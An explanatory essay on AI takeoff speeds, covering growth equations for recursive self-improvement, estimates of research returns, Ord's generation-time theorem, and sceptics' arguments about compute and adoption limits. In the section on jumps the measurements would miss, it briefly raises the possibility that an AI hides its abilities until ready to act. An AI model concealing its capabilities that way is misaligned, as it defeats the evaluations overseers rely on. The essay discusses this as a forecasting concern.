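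Even this rise looks smooth when measured in odds. If we treat the score as a success rate, the odds of success rose from 1:200 in March to about 1:2.3 in July and 1.7:1 by early September. They grew 86-fold in roughly four months and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks, or close to a tripling every month in both periods.

Yudkowsky's objection to gradualists applies to that calculation, because many curves can fit three points and nobody had chosen this scale in advance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians might later discover the hidden score and call the progress gradual, but the score would have been little help to anyone living through the change.

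### Jumps that the measurements would miss

The ECI would show a broad leap by any model that Epoch can test. A model a year ahead of the trend would score about 15 points above it, and none has come close since 2024. The index is much less sensitive to a leap in one ability. If a model suddenly became able to run a complete cyberattack but improved normally at everything else, its score would barely move. As one commenter on Sempere's post argued, a jump in any strategically important ability could matter, regardless of the general trend.

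METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot measure reliably above 16 hours, so a model that could complete 1,000-hour projects might be hard to distinguish from one that could complete 20-hour ones. Naam uses Epoch's rule to estimate that GPT-6 Astra would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 11 hours, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. But that estimate assumes that the old relationship between the two measures still holds, so it cannot show whether that relationship has changed.

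Benchmarks can also differ from the work they are meant to represent. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours. Naam reports that the equivalent horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and that July's results were similar to the average for the period. A model could improve suddenly on one kind of task but not the other.

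AI Impacts' way of measuring jumps works poorly in a field that moves this fast. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress means thirty doublings, or a billionfold increase. A model that raised the horizon from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours in one step would be less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly calculated that a secret $1 trillion project, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

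All these tests also require access to the model and its best performance. A laboratory could achieve a jump in capabilities and keep the system to itself. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was ready to act, a possibility Yudkowsky raised against Christiano. Until then, its scores would stay on or below the trend.

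## When self-improvement accelerates, and when growth is hyperbolic

Human researchers produced nearly all the progress in these historical records, so the records are a poor guide to what would happen if AI did the research. To work that out, forecasters usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in a whole economy. In this equation, more researchers speed up progress, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. This gives a precise form to the premise missing from Good's argument.

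### Jones's equation

Jones wrote the rate of technological progress as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each one is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. People who tackle the same problems duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1, about 1.6 if λ is 0.7, and about 1.3 if λ is 0.4.

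The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives A's percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate with the same researchers falls by a factor of 2^β, which is a 29% drop if β is 0.5.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Jones attributed the long run of exponential progress to exponential population growth. For A to grow at a constant rate, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of L goes with λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If the number of researchers doubles every two years, A doubles every two years when r is 1 and every four years when r is 0.5.

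Research often has diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate. AI has improved much faster than these industries. The computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But AI companies also expanded their research staff and computing power very quickly over that period, so fast progress alone doesn't show that returns are high.

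### Letting AI supply the researchers

Suppose AI can do everything that human AI researchers do. Let C be the computing power available to run these AI researchers, and let A measure how efficiently they run. The amount of research labour is then

L = CA

Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

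If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Ord uses r for the exponent p, so his values are not comparable with those of most other writers, although the threshold is 1 in both cases.

Solomonoff made the same substitution for computer hardware in 1985. Human population growth is also a precedent. Ord cites a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people, which made growth hyperbolic. Better technology no longer leads people in rich countries to have more children, but it could lead to more AI systems that do research.

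Each doubling of A doubles the research staff, which raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^λ. The doubling also makes the next ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
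| Returns to research effort, r | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 12.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 0.9 months | 12 months | 44.8 months |
| Total time for twenty doublings | 7.2 years | 20 years | 41.8 years |

When r is 1.4, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. The times add up to

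1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … = 7.7 years

so the curve reaches infinity after 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. Progress never stops in this case, and A still becomes a million times larger, but it takes more than forty years.

These two futures would be hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 10.4 months in one and 12.9 months in the other, and nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency precisely enough to detect that difference.

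### From one feedback loop to several

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff centred on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues treat these two works as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement.

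Davidson and Daniel Eth then examined whether software would be enough on its own in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They applied the test of whether r exceeds 1 and concluded that the empirical evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress once AI automates AI research.

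Chips can also be part of the loop, since AI might design better chips or help to build and run more factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The high figure for production fits Christiano's point that machines which build more machines can grow exponentially without any new ideas. But production is also the slowest loop to get going, because factories take years to build, while a company can put better software to work almost at once.

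Loops that would fizzle out separately can accelerate together. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of hardware, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^0.8 H^0.3 and dH/dt = H^0.8 S^0.3

If H stays fixed, software has a growth exponent of 0.8, and its growth slows. The same is true of hardware if S stays fixed. If they start level and improve together, S equals H throughout, and each grows at a rate proportional to its own level to the power 1.1. Both then grow hyperbolically, though neither would if it improved alone.

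In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extended this reasoning to a network of research sectors. They made a grid of numbers for how strongly the level of each sector affects progress in every other, and showed that growth explodes when the grid's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue summarizes how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself, and in the example above it is 1.1. They also added an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

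In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assumed that AI fully automates software research but only 5% of work in other sectors. Growth reached infinity within six years. The result holds even if there are tasks that AI can't yet do, provided that automation spreads to them quickly enough. That is a big assumption, because nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate.

Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about the effect of automating research in their review of the macroeconomics of full automation. They found that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth in a wide range of models, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own.

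### How large an explosion would be

Even with r above 1, a software intelligence explosion could be large or small. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also consider how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far algorithms are from the limits of efficiency. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

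The initial speed-up could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated researchers a single company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and models use around 500,000 tokens on a research task that lasts up to eight hours. That is enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within a factor of about ten either way, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems.

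This initial speed-up matters even if r is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.4, r is 0.8, and automation makes the research staff a thousand times larger. Progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4), then slows down. If a doubling of efficiency would have taken the human staff a year, the AI staff would complete about eleven doublings in the first year. The pace would fall back to its old level only after about forty doublings.

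The calculation is generous because it assumes that λ stays the same through an enormous expansion and that nothing else holds research back. Still, it shows that years of progress could happen in months even if r is below 1 and acceleration therefore can't sustain itself. Ord likewise warns that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

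Limits on algorithmic efficiency can keep an explosion small even when r is well above 1. When r is 1.4, the growth rate only quadruples over the first ten doublings, which amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement. If algorithms had room to improve only that much, progress would never get much faster than four times its initial rate.

### Estimates of r

The most detailed recent estimates of r come from Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They took an existing estimate of how quickly each field's software had become more efficient and compared it with growth in the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort. They then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of r fit.

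The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The range with a 90% chance of containing the true value was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. For the other two fields, it was 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be above or below 1 in both.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with a method that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending. On these figures, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. This puts r at about 0.96, on the opposite side of the threshold from the other method's estimate.

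Both ways of measuring effort are flawed because they leave out relevant research. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", a feature inspired by work on computer vision. Figures for OpenAI leave out what its staff learned from outside researchers. Academic research has probably expanded more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would show slower growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

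Other errors could instead make the estimates of r too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent gains from better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer design, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the software gains did depend on growing computing power, r would be lower in a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including those would raise r.

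The data make a value above 1 plausible but are too weak to establish it. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead of more statistics, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### From r to a tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to project how quickly progress could speed up. Averaged over the three fields, the central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The steps are:

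1. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1.40−1.01), or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate becomes ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues project this only if r stays at this level and no other bottleneck appears. In the same equation, A reaches infinity about two months later, so the projection ends shortly before the model must fail.

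The date is less certain than r because it depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r is their ratio. The example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 has practically the same r, but from the same start it would take 31 months to reach a tenfold pace. Ho and Whitfill think the separate exponents can't be estimated well from the data, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. They also consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6.

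The starting pace matters too. If efficiency doubles in 4.5 months, it improves more than sixfold a year. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models was threefold a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months, which would put the tenfold pace about 29 months away. But Chan and colleagues start from today's rate of progress and leave out any initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers. With such a jump, the tenfold pace could arrive much sooner.

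A deeper problem is that A could measure either of two kinds of efficiency. The formula L = CA is exact if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, since halving the cost of running an AI researcher doubles the number a company can afford. But the available estimates of r use training efficiency. More efficient training makes AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous, so the formula then works only if doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers.

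Making researchers smarter could be worth more or less than adding researchers. It could be worth more if one genius makes discoveries that any number of mediocre researchers would miss. Ord notes that the standard model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, and Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

Jones's equation also sets no limit on how much research can be done at once, so with unlimited researchers it allows unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and often need one result before starting the next experiment. Economists have mostly tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, but here it has to describe a research staff that grows a hundredfold in months or years.

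r is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process as well. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect AI progress to include them. Their rough calibration suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The computing power needed for experiments could also bring the effective value of r below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how much is needed.

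### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

No solution of the equation dA/dt = kA^p grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity at a finite date. In August 2026 Ord showed that this limitation comes from the form of the equation, and that real self-improvement could well be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

He replaced kA^p with an unspecified function f(A). If A rises at the rate f(A), it needs a time of about 1/f(A) to rise by one unit. Adding up these times over all levels, from the starting value A₀ upwards, gives the date when A reaches infinity:

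t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A's current value upward. This time is finite when f(A) = A². When f(A) = A log A, it is infinite, so A never reaches infinity, even though it eventually outgrows every exponential.

In Ord's example of how A log A might arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another. The percentage growth rate would then rise with A, but slowly enough that A remained finite at every date.

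Ord's simplest case is a measure that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It rises about 310-fold in the first year and 260,000-fold in the second. Each month multiplies the measure by a finite number, so it is finite at the end of every month. The curve is therefore not hyperbolic, though someone used to the standard equation would conclude that it was because the growth rate rises. Ord gives the smooth version of the curve as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

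An observer measuring this smooth curve's growth exponent after t months would get 1 + 10/t², which is about 2.1 after three months, 1.1 after ten and 1.03 after twenty. The measured exponent would always be above 1, but the curve would never reach infinity. Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about growth after that period. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

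### Why the generation time matters

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord therefore modelled progress as a series of steps, each with its own generation time.

If the generation time never changes, A cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each cycle takes three months and adds A² to A, which is the step-by-step version of p = 2. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after fifteen months. The continuous version of the same process would reach infinity in three months.

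Ord's theorem states exactly what growth to infinity requires. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- A eventually passes every finite level if the cycles continue.

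The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles can happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If A has a ceiling, even infinitely many cycles will not raise it past that ceiling. If the generation times have a finite total and A has no ceiling, A has passed every level by the date the infinite series of cycles ends.

The following examples start from A = 2 and give the generation times in months.

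| Generation times | Change in A each cycle | Does A reach infinity at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Squares: 2, 4, 16, 256, … | No, because each month contains only one cycle |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | Squares: 2, 4, 16, 256, … | No, because the times have no finite total |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | Rises by 1 | Yes, after 2 months |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | Rises by ½, then ¼, then ⅛, … | No, because A never reaches more than 3 |

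For A to become infinite in finite time, generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If they are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ months and so on, they approach zero and more than 91,000 cycles fit into the first year, but infinitely many never fit into any finite period. A therefore stays finite at every date, even if it is squared in every cycle. If the times halve with each cycle, A becomes infinite in finite time even when each cycle only adds 1.

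The doubling time is therefore a poor guide to whether a curve will reach infinity. If A squares itself every month, its doubling time soon falls to days and then minutes, but each generation still takes a month, so A never reaches infinity.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

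Eth and Davidson considered a loop in which each AI finds ways to train the next one faster, so each cycle is shorter than the last. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can now take three months or more, so there is plenty of room to shorten them. But Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, which would end the hyperbolic period.

Nobody expected A to become infinite, so the theorem matters in practice because it identifies a point where hyperbolic growth is likely to break down. On Ord's account, the acceleration could end when the cycles stop getting shorter, while AI's abilities are still far below their maximum. The usual assumption is that growth continues until AI approaches that maximum. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. The theorem makes an explosion in that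 sense much less likely, but it does little to rule out years of progress in months.

### Phases of an explosion

Ord sketches a path that he finds plausible, in which each cycle improves A by a constant percentage and the generation time has a minimum:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and A grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
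3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially again at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each cycle improves A by about 41%, so that two cycles double it. If human researchers need a year for each cycle, A doubles every two years. If automation gradually cuts the cycle to one month, the doubling time falls to two months. The growth rate then stays constant, but A rises 64-fold every year.

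On a graph, the middle of this path looks like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes. The cause is closer to Yudkowsky's argument, because the system doing the research is also the system that improves. The path has no jump, but the change from one growth rate to the other could take a few years or less.

The ceiling could also be far below what people imagine as superintelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks may fall well short of what is physically possible, and an AI might lack the data to learn some skills. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would end with a perfectly rational or all-knowing system, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

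### How the choice of measure matters

Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends partly on the scale. A chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Ord doubts that either scale is the natural one. A measure that grows by 10%, 20% and then 30% a month is growing faster than exponentially, but its logarithm rises as the square of time, which is slower than exponential.

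Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the choice of scale. If A passes every finite level by a certain date, so does the logarithm of A. Researchers using different scales would therefore agree on whether and when the curve reaches infinity, even if they disagreed about whether earlier growth was exponential.

The two measures stop agreeing when one has a maximum and the other does not. An AI that succeeds at 90% of its tasks fails one task in ten on average. At 99% it fails one in a hundred, and at 99.9% one in a thousand. As the AI approached complete reliability at this one set of tasks, a graph of its success rate would approach 100%, while a graph of the average number of tasks between failures would head toward infinity.

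METR's time horizons are somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon could complete tasks like METR's, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly, lack originality or fail at work that the tests do not cover. Ord concludes that horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion.

Most of these models use algorithmic efficiency, which raises a similar problem. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Even unlimited efficiency might not help much where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by separating the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that affect the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities could accelerate sharply without a similar acceleration in the broad ones or in economic output.

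## Why sceptics expect self-improvement to slow down

Software can improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips only if returns to research effort stay above 1 and nothing else holds research back. Sceptics doubt these conditions for different reasons. Some think intelligence is the wrong thing to multiply, some think ideas run short, and others think research has to wait for chips, data or the outside world.

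### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejects the starting point of Good's argument. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long on the sea floor, and a child who grows up without other people does not develop normal human abilities.

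Most of what makes a modern person capable comes from outside the brain, from language, books, mathematics and tools. No individual could build a human-level AI from nothing. Chollet therefore expects that a single very clever machine would add to what civilisation can do but could not replace the billions of people whose work it depends on.

Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, give a similar example from baseball. A batter's brain has to predict the path of the ball and coordinate dozens of muscles, but even an infinitely clever brain could not hit every pitch, because some are out of reach and others are too fast. They call this "intelligence saturation", meaning that each addition to intelligence helps less than the last in a given task.

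Chollet also argues that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, notation and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years, yet he judges that physics made no greater leaps between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. As a field grows, its problems get harder, its researchers find it more difficult to coordinate, and newcomers need longer to train. He concludes that self-improving systems usually progress linearly, or speed up for a while and then level off.

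In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn to do what humans do, so the brain matters a great deal even when the environment is the same. An AI would also start with access to the culture that Chollet describes, as language models already do. The history of science contains no example of research done with a better kind of brain, because every scientist so far has had the same kind.

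The claim of linear progress is also hard to apply to AI software. There is no agreed unit for advances in physics, but algorithmic efficiency can be measured. It has grown exponentially, although the effort behind it has too.

Chollet has since become much less sceptical that human-level AI will arrive soon. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills and published the first ARC puzzles to measure it. Language models did badly on them for years. When OpenAI's o3 scored well at the end of 2024, he called it a real advance in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. In 2025, he shortened his forecast for human-level AI from about ten years to about five.

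That change is compatible with his 2017 argument, which is about what happens after machines reach human level. But the change makes the part about culture less reassuring, because a machine that learns new skills efficiently could absorb much of civilisation's knowledge without growing up in it for decades.

### Thorstad against Chalmers

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a version of the premise missing from Good's argument. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. So if one machine can design another that is 10% more intelligent, the new machine can do the same, and so on. The eighth successor would then be more than twice as intelligent as the first machine, and the 49th more than a hundred times as intelligent.

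Chalmers recognised that returns to self-improvement might diminish. If the first step raises intelligence by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5% and so on, it never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. He thought this unlikely near the human level, because fairly small differences between people, such as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce very large differences in what they can design.

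In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and that comparisons between people are weak evidence about whether improvement would continue through many generations of machines. Turing, for example, worked at the beginning of computer science, when many basic ideas had not yet been found.

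Thorstad's main evidence that such ideas run short comes from the economics of innovation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that sustaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every industry they examined.

The magazine Asterisk has disputed the wider conclusion, suggesting that a shortage of good ideas may not be why economic growth has slowed. This objection is weaker for computer chips, because Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers directly with a technical result.

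But the chip figures also support the best reply to Thorstad. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. If density doubled about every two years for four decades, it doubled some twenty times in the same period. Density therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research effort, which would put r for chips at about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but far too slowly to stop an explosion if each improvement had increased the number of researchers in proportion.

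In reality it did not, because better chips do not turn into engineers or factories. The calculation also credits researchers with gains that came partly from better equipment and larger investments. Even so, it shows that the sceptic's conclusion requires returns to diminish steeply enough to outweigh the growth in research labour, and that Chalmers's premise has to fail by a wide margin, not just in principle.

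Thorstad also argues that intelligence might not grow exponentially even if hardware does. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce roughly linear gains in performance. A machine with a thousand times as much hardware might therefore be only somewhat better at designing its successor.

But linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning, so the chess results can support either side. Applying Thorstad's point to self-improvement would require knowing how much research speeds up when the researcher improves by a given amount, which chess ratings do not measure.

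### Methods, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on how technologies spread, distinguishing progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can advance within months, but adoption can take decades because companies have to retrain staff, change their procedures and satisfy regulators.

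Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their historical model. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came around forty years later, after owners had redesigned buildings and working practices so that each machine could have its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it independently.

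They developed the point about reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), written with Stephan Rabanser and others. The paper tests whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, give consistent results across repeated attempts and cope with small changes to a task. Across the 14 models it compares, capabilities had improved a lot but reliability only slightly. Customers who cannot tell which attempts will fail still have to check all of them.

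This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but a weaker one against fast progress inside AI laboratories. Those laboratories own the product, write their own rules and can use a new model on the day they finish it. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, it offers clear measures of success, and AI companies have more data about their own work than about anyone else's.

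Adoption may also come in bursts. Noahpinion, a blog by the economist Noah Smith, cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery in which productivity rose very quickly once the technology became worth adopting, and then stopped rising. If AI becomes worth adopting in many industries at about the same time, the decades of slow diffusion seen with earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast it will spread.

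Smith also points out in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that employment and daily life had barely changed, even though AI had recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. Some people blame this on obstacles such as regulation and management, while others suggest that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

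These explanations lead to different forecasts. If obstacles are holding AI back, removing them could release a lot of growth at once. That wouldn't happen if most work gains little from more intelligence. Körding and Marinescu lean towards the second explanation for jobs with a physical part. AI may write perfect lesson plans, but pupils still learn much more with a teacher in the room, as school closures during the pandemic showed.

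### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments, rather than of researchers, limits the leading laboratories. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times more computing power.

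How much this matters for an explosion depends on whether chips and research labour are substitutes or complements. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. If every idea needs one full experiment, labour and chips are complements, and the laboratory will still test only ten ideas a week after adding a thousand researchers. If the extra researchers can instead work out on paper which ideas will fail, or design much smaller experiments that give the same answer, their labour can substitute for some of the chips.

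Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other. Higher values mean easier replacement, and the dividing line is 1. The following table shows the pace of research, relative to the start, when labour grows and the number of chips stays fixed. It uses a standard formula in which labour and chips start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
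|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

At σ = 0.5, even a million times as much labour does not quite double the pace. When σ is above 1, more labour can eventually make up for almost any shortage of chips. Small increases in labour are little help in telling which case applies, because the rows for σ = 1 and σ = 2 are still close together when labour has grown tenfold.

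The Gemini researcher's guess can be put into the same framework. If ten times the computing power makes research five times faster, and ten times as much of both inputs makes it ten times faster, then ten times the labour alone would make it twice as fast. At σ = 1, a thousand times the labour would speed research up about eightfold, which is still a large gain but far smaller than the increase in labour.

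Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more computing power per researcher. In their basic specification, companies did so, and σ was about 2.6, which implies that researchers and computing power were substitutes.

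Their second specification accounts for the growth of the largest models. Experiments on small models may no longer show what works at the frontier, so Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments of nearly frontier size each company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is effectively zero because a negative value has no meaning here. On this estimate, labour and chips are almost strict complements, and a fixed stock of chips would prevent a software intelligence explosion however many AI researchers a company had.

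The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption about experiments. Chan and colleagues think nobody yet knows whether the assumption is right. Small experiments may miss effects that appear only in very large models. But researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and AI might improve those predictions. Data from four companies over ten years are also weak evidence about a workforce that suddenly becomes thousands of times larger.

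Even if σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's theory also requires that ideas not get harder to find too quickly. A favourable result on chips would therefore not answer Thorstad's objection.

### Other inputs that could run short

Cunningham and colleagues list several more inputs whose scarcity could weaken the loop. AI agents might write code well but lack the "taste" to choose worthwhile projects, leaving human judgement scarce. There could also be a shortage of chips to run the agents, or of chips and data to train the next model.

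A single slow task can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes 95% of research instantaneous and people still do the remaining 5% at their old speed, research goes only 20 times faster. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that negotiating to obtain undigitised scientific papers might be such a task. But it also notes that people have guessed badly before about which tasks would resist automation. Designing new algorithms looked fairly safe until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

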